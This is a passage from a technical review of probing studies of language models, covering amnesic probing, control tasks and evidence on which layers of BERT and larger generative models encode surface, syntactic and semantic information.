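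Contrary to Hewitt and Liang, the paper also concludes that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can train, whatever its size. Any probe gives only a lower bound on mutual information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. The paper estimated mutual information this way for a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared the results with those for fastText, a set of fixed word vectors. BERT's estimates for parts of speech were higher than fastText's in only five languages. Its estimates for dependency labels were higher in all eleven, by at most 12 percent of the total uncertainty.

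That figure makes the gain look smaller than it is. In English, the uncertainty about a dependency label is 4.48 bits. The fixed vectors reduce it to 1.00 bit and BERT to 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that remains when only the word is known. Some of the part-of-speech gains were negative. True mutual information can't be negative, so real probes evidently don't measure information in the strict sense. The negative values occurred because the probes had limited training data.

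The paper proposes that research should study how easy information is to extract, but it leaves others to define ease. Voita and Titov's code length is one definition. In this sense, claiming that layer 7 of BERT encodes syntax means that a simple rule, learned from a moderate number of examples, can read syntax from that layer's vectors. Ease of extraction matters because later parts of the model may also be able to use information in a simple form, though it doesn't show that they do.

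### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by deleting a property from BERT's vectors and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. They first train a linear probe for the property. If the probe relies on one direction $w$, they remove that direction from every vector:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Removing the direction $w = (1, 0)$ from $h = (3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. A new probe may find the property in other directions, so the researchers train one on the altered vectors, remove its directions too, and repeat until a linear probe beats guessing the most common label by no more than one point. Then they pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer.

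Removing directions can hurt a model's performance whatever information they contain, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. In the table, BERT receives the whole sentence, including the word it has to predict, and its accuracy before any removal is about 94 percent.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
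|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can decode but the output layer doesn't depend on. A linear probe finds the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, compared with 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Yet deleting that information doesn't hurt the model's performance, although an earlier layer may have used it already.

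Parts of speech provide the best evidence that BERT uses the information a probe finds. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. BERT recovers fully when the researchers give it the correct tags and retrain its output layer. The effect remains when BERT predicts masked words, as in its original training. Accuracy there falls from 57.0 to 33.3 percent, compared with 54.6 percent when random directions are removed. Most of the loss is on grammatical words. Accuracy on masked determiners such as "the" falls from 82 to 17 percent and on conjunctions from 78 to 4 percent, while accuracy on nouns falls only from 43 to 34 percent.

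Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses dependency labels, but their evidence is weak. Removing the label information deleted almost the entire vector, and deleting the same number of random directions did nearly the same damage. With masked words, the two results were identical at 4.67 percent.

Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removing the property was 0.085. Six points are too few to rule out a real relation, but the phrase boundaries alone show that a high score doesn't imply that the model uses the property. The layer where a property is easiest to read also may not be the layer where removing it does the most damage. When the word is visible, a probe identifies the 12 parts of speech with more than 80 percent accuracy in every layer, but removing them does by far the most damage in layer 11. When the word is masked, removing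 them does the most damage in layers 3 and 12, although a probe identifies them accurately only towards the last layers.

Amnesic probing leaves behind any information about a property that a linear probe cannot find, and it also removes anything that tends to occur together with the property. Later layers sometimes recovered a property that the researchers had deleted from earlier layers, so some trace of it had remained.

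Other studies in Belinkov's review give mixed results. In one, researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so was useless for the task. Probes could still predict the property from the models' vectors. In another, researchers used a probe to adjust a recurrent model's vectors towards the correct grammatical number. The model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, which suggests that it uses what the probe found. A third study found that properties with shorter code lengths were more likely to influence a model's predictions. Belinkov advises researchers to measure the probe's complexity when they make claims about how easily a property can be extracted, and to use an intervention when they make claims about whether the model uses it.

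### Probes in recent studies

These controls had become common by 2025 and 2026. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as the standard check on a probe's accuracy. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows Hewitt and Liang's method, assigning each word a random part of speech. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses code length instead of accuracy, and *Derivational Probing* (2025) applies the structural probe at successive layers to trace how a model builds a parse tree.

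Researchers have also adapted control tasks to properties unrelated to word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines vectors from the reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B write out before answering. Only some of these vectors recover the answer when patched in, and the study trained probes to predict which ones do. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position.

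The study used two controls for this. The first gives all vectors from the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by recognizing the position. The second shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position, so only position can help the probe predict them. The study measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen vector that works higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. All 50 probes at the layers the study focuses on beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen. The labels record the result of an intervention on the model, whereas those in the early studies were linguists' annotations.

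## What lower, middle and upper layers encode

By 2019, several groups had concluded that the lower layers of a language model contain information about individual words, the middle layers about grammar, and the upper layers about meaning. This became the standard picture of BERT. The evidence for it comes almost entirely from probes, which show where information is easiest to extract, and that may not be where the model uses it. Surface information does fade in the upper layers, but whether syntax comes before semantics depends on which tasks count as semantic and how one measures depth.

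### Layers in recurrent networks

The first studies of this kind examined translation systems built from LSTMs. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained classifiers on vectors from different layers to predict parts of speech and the grammatical form of words. The classifiers predicted these properties of single words more accurately from lower layers than from upper ones.

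A follow-up by Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, added semantic tags, which separate uses of a word that part-of-speech tags treat alike. "Herself" is the same part of speech in *Sarah bought herself a book* and *Sarah herself bought a book*, but has a different semantic tag in each. The researchers trained four-layer encoders to translate English into five languages and probed each layer for both kinds of tag. The table gives accuracy in percent.

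| Target language | Part of speech, layer 1 | Part of speech, layer 4 | Semantic tag, layer 1 | Semantic tag, layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 92.4 | 92.1 | 87.9 | 88.3 |
| Spanish | 91.9 | 92.4 | 87.7 | 88.6 |
| French | 92.1 | 92.5 | 87.8 | 88.4 |
| Russian | 92.1 | 92.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Chinese | 91.5 | 90.5 | 87.7 | 87.7 |

The study concludes that higher layers are better for semantics and that lower layers tend to be better for parts of speech. Higher layers do score better on semantics for four of the five target languages, but by less than one point. For parts of speech, layer 1 is best with three target languages and layer 4 with the other two. Giving every word its most frequent tag scores 91.95 percent on parts of speech, so those probes show little use of context. Scores on both tasks rise far more between the word embeddings and layer 1, by about 4 and 6 points, than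 between any higher layers.

The training task also affects what the upper layers encode. An encoder trained to reproduce its English input did so almost perfectly, but its top layer scored only 86.9 percent on parts of speech and 82.1 percent on semantic tags.

Stronger evidence for an order came from language models. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) compared a 4-layer LSTM, a 6-layer transformer and a 16-layer convolutional network. Parts of speech were easiest to predict from layer 1 of the LSTM, layer 2 of the transformer and layer 3 of the convolutional network. Constituents were easiest to predict from the same layer or a higher one, and coreference was easiest to predict near the top of all three networks.

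The researchers tested coreference without training a probe. For each pronoun, they first subtracted the average vector of the phrase around it, because neighbouring words have similar vectors. They then picked the earlier noun that agreed with the pronoun in number and had the most similar vector. The best layers found the right noun 52 to 57 percent of the time. Picking the first noun that agreed in number was correct 47 percent of the time, and a full coreference system was correct 64 percent of the time. Since three quite different architectures gave the same order, the order probably has more to do with predicting words, or with the tasks, than with the design of transformers.

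*Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) used linear probes to test several models, including BERT, on seventeen tasks. In LSTMs, the first layer was consistently the most useful, and higher layers became steadily more specialized in predicting words. In transformers, the middle layers were the most useful, and this specialization did not increase steadily with depth.

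Liu and colleagues also showed how much a linear probe can miss. In one task, probes had to name the constituent three levels above a word in the sentence's tree. On ELMo's vectors, a linear probe scored 67.5, a probe with a hidden layer scored 78.8, and one that also read the vectors of other words in the sentence scored 85.0. When a linear probe does badly at some layer, the information may still be present in a more complex form or in the vectors of other words.

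### Ten tasks in twelve layers

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) directly tested whether lower layers encode surface information, middle layers syntax and upper layers semantics. They gave BERT-base whole sentences, took the [CLS] token's vector after each layer, and trained classifiers on these vectors for ten tasks: two on surface information, three on syntax and five on semantics. They repeated the tests on a BERT with random weights.

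| Task | Level | Best layer | Layers within one point of the best | Best score | Untrained BERT, same layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | Surface | 3 | 2–3 | 96.2 | 92.3 |
| Which word from a list it contains | Surface | 4 | 4–5 | 69.8 | 0.2 |
| Depth of its syntax tree | Syntactic | 6 | 2, 5–6 | 41.3 | 28.3 |
| Its top-level constituents | Syntactic | 7 | 6–9 | 84.1 | 44.6 |
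| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | Syntactic | 9 | 9–12 | 87.0 | 49.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | Semantic | 9 | 5–12 | 90.0 | 62.0 |
| Number of the subject | Semantic | 6 | 6–10 | 88.1 | 66.2 |
| Number of the direct object | Semantic | 7 | 4–9 | 82.2 | 61.1 |
| Whether a noun or verb is out of place | Semantic | 12 | 11–12 | 65.2 | 49.9 |
| Whether two joined clauses are swapped | Semantic | 9 | 9–10 | 78.7 | 49.8 |

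Jawahar and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that BERT has surface information at the bottom, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. The surface tasks peak lowest, but the syntactic tasks peak in layers 6, 7 and 9, and so do four of the five semantic tasks. Only the fifth, the one with the misplaced noun or verb, peaks at the top.

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) measures this overlap with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares tasks in pairs. Of the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, the semantic task peaks in a higher layer in eight, a lower layer in three and the same layer in four. Adjusted for ties, the correlation is 0.269, compared with 0.596 for all ten tasks. The paper also assigns each task a layer of its own, choosing the assignment with the best combined scores.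 The semantic task is then higher in eight pairs and lower in seven, and the correlation falls to 0.049. These results don't establish that semantic tasks tend to peak in higher layers than syntactic ones, though eight tasks are too few to rule out a modest trend.

Many of the peaks are also nearly flat. Accuracy on tense stays between 89.5 and 90.0 percent from layer 5 to layer 12, so calling layer 9 the best means little. Many linguists also consider tense and noun number to be matters of grammar, and Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer who objected to calling them semantic. Moving the three tasks that test them to the syntactic group would leave only two semantic tasks, which peak in layers 9 and 12, and the original claim would look better supported.

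Comparing BERT with an untrained version helps separate what training adds from what the architecture provides. On sentence length, the untrained network scores 92.3 percent in layer 3 and 90.9 percent in layer 12, while the trained network falls to 69.5 percent in layer 12. Training therefore makes the upper layers worse at this task, and Jawahar and colleagues suggest that more complex information replaces sentence length. For some tasks, the gain over the untrained network is largest in a different layer from the one with the highest accuracy. Accuracy on the subject's number peaks in layer 6, but the gain peaks in layer 9. For the object's number, the gain is largest in layer 1, where the untrained network scores only 50.4 percent.

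Using the [CLS] vector also complicates the results because information about a sentence's words can only reach that vector through attention, layer by layer. A probe of [CLS] for the words in the sentence scores 24.9 percent after layer 1 and 69.8 percent after layer 4, although each word's own vector must identify it well from the start. Some of the peaks may therefore show when information reaches [CLS], which can be later than the layer where it first becomes available in other vectors.

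A second experiment, which used the word vectors themselves, gave a different result for syntax. The researchers built vectors for 3,000 short phrases and 500 stretches of text that weren't phrases, then grouped them all into ten clusters by similarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between the clusters and the types of phrase was 0.38 in layer 1, 0.20 in layer 6 and 0.19 in layer 12. So the syntactic difference between a noun phrase and a verb phrase is clearest at the bottom. This difference is also local, since the first and last words of a phrase often show which type it is.

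### Agreement across intervening nouns

Distance seems to matter at least as much as the level of the linguistic label. In *the keys to the cabinet are on the table*, the verb agrees with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. Researchers call "cabinet" an attractor because it comes between the subject and the verb and differs from the subject in number. Jawahar and colleagues masked the verb and trained a probe on its vector to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural.

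| Layer | No attractor | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 40.4 | 23.2 | 21.5 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 94.4 | 53.0 | 33.0 | 29.1 | 30.1 |
| 7 | 95.5 | 72.4 | 53.0 | 43.5 | 41.1 |
| 8 | 95.7 | 75.7 | 58.7 | 48.9 | 45.5 |
| 9 | 95.5 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| 12 | 94.1 | 62.8 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 46.4 |

Without attractors, the score hardly changes with depth. With one attractor, it almost doubles between layers 1 and 8. Guessing would give a score of about 50, but some scores are far lower. Apparently, the vector at the verb's position in the lower layers reflects nearby nouns, which lead the probe to the wrong answer.

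This is good evidence that BERT needs several layers to connect a verb with a distant subject. Jawahar and colleagues add that BERT needs more layers for harder sentences. The best layer does move from 8 to 9 when there are three or four attractors, but even layer 9 then does no better than guessing. Earlier tests had found BERT itself surprisingly good at agreement, so the poor results may be partly due to the probe.

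A third experiment suggests that grammatical structure starts to matter more than word order around layer 5. The researchers approximated each sentence's vector by a sum over its words, in which each word contributed according to its role. This role was either the word's position from left to right or its place in the syntax tree. Using position gave a smaller error in layers 2 to 4, and using the tree gave a smaller one from layer 5 upwards (in layer 12, 0.0278 for the tree against 0.0305 for position).

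### The pipeline in BERT-large

Before neural networks became dominant, language software often worked as a pipeline. One program tagged parts of speech, another parsed the sentence, and later ones found semantic roles and coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used edge probing on eight tasks to look for the same order in the 24 layers of BERT-large.

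A separate probe for every layer would be misleading, they argue, since information about a word may be spread over several layers. They therefore gave each probe a learned mixture of all layers, from the embeddings (layer 0) to the top layer $L$:

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell\, h_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad s = \text{softmax}(a)$$

The probe learns the numbers $a$ and $\gamma$ during training. The resulting weights $s_\ell$ sum to 1, and their centre of gravity summarizes which layers the probe relies on:

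$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell\, s_\ell$$

The other measure, cumulative scoring, uses a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on. The gain from layer $\ell$ is the rise in F1 score when the probe can also use that layer, and the expected layer is the average layer weighted by these gains:

$$\Delta_\ell = \text{Score}(P_\ell) - \text{Score}(P_{\ell-1}), \qquad \bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

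Suppose a four-layer model has mixing weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for layers 0 to 4. The centre of gravity is $0.1 + 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.5$. If the cumulative scores are 70, 82, 88, 90 and 90, the gains are 12, 6, 2 and 0, and the expected layer is $(12 + 12 + 6)/20 = 1.5$. The two measures can differ this much because a probe can rely on layer 3, where the information is easiest to use, even if two layers are enough to get most examples right.

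In BERT-large, Tenney and colleagues found the same order on both measures: parts of speech, constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in BERT-base. Each task appeared at about the same relative height, although BERT-base has half as many layers.

The two measures gave different answers about where in the network this happens. For many tasks, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since the probe can guess many labels from the word and its neighbours. At layer 0, 89 percent of part-of-speech tags are already correct. Harder cases need more layers, and the largest weights lie on or just above the last layers that still improve the score. "Syntax is in layer 5" and "syntax is in layer 12" could therefore both be fair descriptions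 of the same network, the first of where easy examples are solved and the second of where the information is in its most useful form.

Some semantic tasks, such as classifying the relation between two nouns and labeling semantic proto-roles (the properties of a participant in an event), could hardly be localized to particular layers. Their mixing weights were close to uniform, and their scores improved gradually through almost all the layers. The weights for syntactic tasks were more concentrated. Tenney and colleagues leave open whether semantic information is inherently harder to localize or BERT just represents it poorly.

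The researchers also followed single sentences through the layers, and the order often didn't hold. In a sentence beginning *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*, "smoked" means "beat". In the lower layers, the probe labelled "Toronto" as a place. Higher up, the semantic-role probe settled on "Toronto" as the one being beaten, and the entity label changed only after that, from a place to an organization, the sports team. In a pipeline, the entity type would be identified before the role. The example shows that the order is an average over many sentences. It doesn't show that the role caused the entity label to change, since the labels come from separate probes and they didn't intervene on either.

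### Dutch and multilingual models

The BERT in these studies was trained on English. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) repeated the analysis in Dutch with two 12-layer models, the Dutch BERTje and a multilingual BERT trained on 104 languages. They probed for parts of speech, dependencies, named entities and coreference.

Both models showed roughly the same order as English BERT. The mixing weights rose to a peak in layers 5 to 9 and fell towards the top. De Vries and colleagues suggest that they fell because BERT has to output words, so its last layers shift from encoding general categories to encoding particular words. The weights always peaked earlier in the multilingual model than in the Dutch one. The multilingual model has a larger vocabulary drawn from many languages, and may need more layers to get from general categories back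 to words.

They then looked more closely at parts of speech. They trained a probe on each of the 13 sets of vectors in each model, and all 26 probes were right about 85 percent of the words. In the remaining 1,720 words, different classes followed different paths:

- Scores on closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, rose for about six layers and then stayed level.
- Verbs kept improving for longer than nouns did.
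- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the upper layers.

The probes also more often mistook verbs for determiners in the lower half of the models, and nouns for adjectives in the upper half. Even this task, the simplest of them, therefore can't be assigned to a single layer, and a peak in overall accuracy combines gains for some words with losses for others.

### How firm the order is

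Niu and colleagues also re-examined the pipeline result. Across the eight tasks, pipeline order correlated strongly with expected layer (0.933) but only weakly with centre of gravity (0.319), a correlation that could easily arise by chance with so few tasks.

They also argue that the expected layer is hard to interpret, because it does not distinguish gains that come late from gains that are spread out. If the 20 points of gain in the four-layer model came evenly, 5 per layer, the expected layer would be 2.5 instead of 1.5, although nothing in particular happens in the upper layers. In a 24-layer model, perfectly even gains give an expected layer of 12.5. The most semantic tasks have the most evenly spread gains, so they would come out as late in any case. A measure of how unevenly the gains are distributed predicts a task's place in the pipeline almost as well as the expected layer does,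 with a correlation of −0.869.

The largest single gain comes in the first four layers for all eight tasks, and in layer 1 for six of them. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit another description equally well, in which BERT has surface, syntactic and semantic information side by side throughout its layers, with semantic information spread most evenly. That is a fair reading of the gains, but performance on coreference and semantic roles still improves in layers where performance on parts of speech no longer does.

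They also built a new probe, GridLoc, which learns two sets of weights for each sentence, one over its tokens and one over BERT's layers. They ran it on the ten sentence tasks with 20 random seeds and recorded 30 stages of training for each. The correlation between a task's level and its most heavily weighted layer was 0.503 across all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks, much as before.

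The layer weights were unstable. The most heavily weighted layer varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation ranging from 0.6 layers for tree depth to 2.4 for tense. For the task with swapped neighbouring words, it was 2.16 with one seed and 0.78 with another. By contrast, the token weights were consistent and easy to understand. The tense probe relied on the verb or its ending, the subject-number probe on the subject, and the probe for swapped words on the words that had changed places.

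Tree depth was the exception, because the probe used different tokens in different layers. Prepositions got their largest weights around layer 3 on average, verbs around layer 5 and nouns around layer 7. So the probe relied on different parts of speech at different depths, even though the pipeline treats part of speech as a single level. However, GridLoc's weights are attention weights, and the dispute over attention as explanation showed that different weights can produce the same predictions, so the variation between seeds may come from the probe as much as from BERT.

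### Magnetic vectors

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (Liu, Srinivasan and Penn, 2026) partly supports the pipeline without using probes, although Penn also co-wrote the 2022 critique. The evidence comes from the lengths of token vectors and the angles between them. To test whether a token is a "magnet" in a given layer, Liu, Srinivasan and Penn compute the cosine similarity between its vector and every token vector in the text, then fit a straight line that predicts each vector's length from its similarity. The magnet's strength is the share of variance that the line explains ($R^2$). The magnet is "repelling" if vectors that point the same way as the token tend to be shorter, and "attracting" if they tend to be longer.

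Suppose the vectors for three words have similarities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to the vector for "the", and lengths of 10, 7 and 4. Plotting length against similarity puts the points exactly on a downward-sloping line, so "the" is a repelling magnet of the greatest possible strength. "Repelling magnet" is a metaphor, since the calculation finds a correlation between direction and length and doesn't show that one vector changes another.

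Liu and colleagues ran 100 English paragraphs through BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 3B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. In a generative model, earlier tokens can't depend on later ones, so they repeated each paragraph and analysed the second copy. In the early layers of all five models, function words such as "the" and "was" tended to be repelling magnets, with correlations as high as 0.8 between magnetism and word type. The correlation weakened with depth, and many tokens changed polarity in the middle layers.

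To connect this with syntax and semantics, they fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging and on sentiment classification. They then replaced the vectors of strong magnets ($R^2$ above 0.5) with zeros, using repelling magnets in the first three layers and attracting ones in the last three. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Layer | Tagging, random tokens | Tagging, magnets | Sentiment, random tokens | Sentiment, magnets |
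|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0 | 6.8 | 77.9 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 83.8 | 80.8 |
| 3 | 85.8 | 42.7 | 89.6 | 81.8 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.7 | 85.1 |
| 11 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 91.0 | 76.3 |
| 12 | 92.9 | 90.2 | 90.4 | 69.6 |

The paper reports accuracies of 91.5 percent for tagging and 94.9 percent for sentiment before any removal. These two figures may be swapped, since tagging accuracy is 94.9 percent even after the removals in layers 10 and 11.

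The contrast between the tasks is large, and the random control shows that it doesn't come merely from losing some tokens. But it supports the pipeline less directly than the paper suggests. A word's identity, which the embeddings already contain, is usually enough to tell whether it is a function word or a content word, so that task requires no grammatical analysis. The tasks also differ in form, since tagging needs a label for every word, while sentiment needs only one per text, which BERT classifiers normally compute from the final [CLS] vector alone. The analysis of magnets includes special tokens, so if [CLS] is often among the attracting magnets in the upper layers, zeroing it would ruin the sentiment score whatever those layers do with meaning.

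On question answering, Liu and colleagues found that in layers 9 to 12 the tokens of the correct answer were much more repelling than other tokens. This BERT had been fine-tuned to mark the answer, so its last layers had to separate those tokens somehow. They acknowledge that they tested the effect on tasks only in BERT and only in English, and that they cannot explain why magnets form. They describe the result as evidence that early magnets matter for syntactic tasks and late ones for semantic tasks, but they tested only one syntactic task.

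### Layer studies of large generative models

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models. BERT and its variants account for 58 percent of the results, and 69 percent of the papers studied only English. Among the 56 probing studies that name a best location for syntax, the middle layers were the most common answer. The studies generally describe syntax as encoded more strongly there, but not exclusively, and papers may differ on which layers they call "middle" or "upper". Graichen and colleagues favour a gradual and overlapping change with depth over a strict pipeline. Geva and colleagues' work on the keys of feed-forward sublayers suggests a similar shift from shallow to semantic patterns.

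The largest model in these studies is DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) compared its vectors for about 2,000 pairs of sentences that have the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as *The weary traveler stopped at an inn* and *A clever fox hid behind a bush*. They also generated a paraphrase of each original sentence, which keeps the meaning but often changes the grammar.

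Their similarity measure compares nearest neighbours. Suppose sentence 12 is the nearest neighbour of sentence 5 among the originals. If the model's vectors reflect grammar, the grammatical twin of sentence 12 should also be close to the twin of sentence 5. The researchers average over all such cases and scale the result so that 0 means no relation and 1 means the nearest neighbours always match.

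The similarity was above 0.7 in every layer for grammatical twins. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and clearly lower again only in the last layer. Semantic information in this model thus rises noticeably with depth, while syntactic information is available throughout. Qwen2 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion) gave similar results, although in Gemma the semantic peak came earlier and was followed by a dip.

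To separate syntactic from semantic information, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence. Differences in meaning should largely cancel out, leaving a syntactic average. For a semantic average, they used translations of the sentence into six languages. They then removed the part of each sentence vector that points along one of these averages, as in amnesic probing but without a trained classifier.

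The researchers used two tests on the altered vectors to measure how selective the removal is. They used a linear classifier to identify the sentence's part-of-speech sequence, and they checked whether the right paraphrase was among the three most similar. The table gives the share of correct answers in the best layer.

| Removed from the sentence vector | Part-of-speech sequence | Paraphrase in the top three |
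|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Syntactic average | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Semantic average | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Syntactic average of another sequence | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Semantic average of another sentence | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Each removal worsens results on the matching test and leaves results on the other intact. The neighbour measure is less clear-cut, because removing the syntactic average also makes paraphrases considerably less similar. The two kinds of information are therefore at least partly separate in this model, though many of the same layers contain both.

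The syntactic similarity in the first layers may be high simply because the twins have the same classes of words in the same positions and often share function words. The researchers compared the last six tokens one position at a time, so these matches would produce some similarity even if the model had not yet analysed the sentence's structure. The sentences also had at most ten words, so the test provides little evidence about the long-distance relations for which BERT needed its middle layers.

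Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, did not find the expected three stages of sentiment processing in GPT-2 small. The study patched activations between pairs of sentences in the model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11. Swapping a positive word for a negative one had its strongest effects in layers 0 to 3, at the position of that word. Hatua then changed the context, for example by adding "not", and expected the effects to peak in the middle layers, but they peaked either in layers 0 to 2 or in layer 11. The paper describes 14 types of contextual change but reports results for 15, and it lists one type in both groups, so it is unclear exactly how many types belong to each group.

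This is weaker evidence against a role for the middle layers than it seems. The experiment measured each patch's effect on the output of a linear probe that reads GPT-2's final vectors, and a patch in layer 11 changes those vectors almost directly. A large effect there shows that the layer contains the result of combining "not" with "good", but lower layers may have computed that result.

A model does not necessarily use all the syntactic information that a probe can find. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) compares three accuracies on syntactic tests: those of the model's own answers, a readout through its output layer, and the best probe on its internal vectors. For the base version of Llama 3.2 1B, they were 57.3, 68.8 and 81.2 percent. In the version trained to follow instructions, all three were lower, at 51.0, 58.3 and 62.5 percent, and the gap between answers and probe shrank from about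 24 points to about 12. In Gemma 4 E4B, the gap was only 4 points. The best probe score at any depth is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will handle the same grammar in its output.

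## Testing layers by skipping, swapping and early decoding

Researchers can also study how layers differ without training a classifier on linguistic labels. They can compare the layers' vectors directly, convert each layer's vectors into a prediction of the next token, or delete or reorder layers to see which abilities fail. These studies give good evidence that the first and last layers differ from the ones in between, but much weaker evidence that the upper layers specialize in meaning.

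### How the training task shapes a token's vector

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same 6-layer transformer on the same English text for three tasks: translating, predicting the next token, and recovering masked tokens as BERT does. To measure how much information a token's vector retains about the token itself at each layer, they sorted the vectors of 5 million occurrences of common tokens into 10,000 clusters and estimated the mutual information between cluster and token.

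In the next-token model, this information fell steadily with depth. In the translation encoder it fell only a little, since the decoder still needs the word's identity. In the masked model it fell and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction. Estimates of mutual information from clusters are rough, but a separate test based on nearest neighbours gave almost the same curves.

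They used the same neighbour test for grammar, using labels called CCG supertags, which specify what a word can combine with on its left and right. In the masked model, a word's nearest neighbours shared its tag less often in the higher layers. In the next-token model, the vectors first reflected the part of the tag about earlier words, then lost it as they began to reflect the part about later words. Both results fit de Vries and colleagues' explanation that probes rely less on the top layers because those layers have to prepare an output token.

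The researchers also suspect that the rare-word heads in the first layer of translation models result from overfitting. When they randomly replaced 10 percent of the input tokens during training, rare tokens no longer had an extreme influence in that layer.

### Context-specific vectors and useful features

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, compared a word's vectors in different sentences, using BERT-base, GPT-2 and ELMo. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way. Even unrelated words have fairly similar vectors in these models, so Ethayarajh subtracts the average similarity of random words $x$ and $y$:

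$$\text{SelfSim}^*(w) = \underset{j \neq k}{\text{mean}}\, \cos\big(h(w, s_j),\, h(w, s_k)\big) - \underset{x,\,y}{\text{mean}}\, \cos\big(h(x),\, h(y)\big)$$

Here $h(w, s_j)$ is the vector of word $w$ in sentence $s_j$. If random words have a similarity of 0.99, two uses of "dog" with a similarity of 0.95 are less alike than unrelated words, even though 0.95 alone would seem to show that context hardly matters. The correction matters most in GPT-2, where the average similarity of random words is about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

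In all three models, the corrected similarity was lower in higher layers, so the vectors there depended more on context. Words such as "the" and "of" had some of the lowest similarities, although they have few distinct meanings. A vector can therefore depend on context without encoding the sense of its word. Cosine similarity can also depend heavily on a few very large coordinates, such as those that mark attention sinks.

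In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The models included BERT, Pythia, Llama 3 and Mamba, which doesn't use attention. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one, and the average gain ranged from 2 to 16 points. The best layer was often about halfway up. This suggests that meaning isn't concentrated at the top, because if it were, the last layer should be the best one for comparing texts.

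Skean and colleagues explain this by compression. They put the vectors in a matrix $Z$, compute the eigenvalues of $ZZ^\top$, divide each by their total to get shares $p_i$, and take the entropy:

$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

$\exp(S)$ is 2 if the vectors use two directions equally, and about 1.06 if one direction has 99 percent of the total. In generative models, the entropy of the tokens in a text drops sharply in the middle layers, and the researchers argue that these layers discard noise while keeping useful information.

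Compression can't be the whole explanation, because the middle layers also perform best in BERT, where the entropy changes much less. The paper's theorems also link higher entropy across texts to vectors that better withstand small changes in the input. The paper also mentions a simpler explanation, that the last layer is too specialized for the training task.

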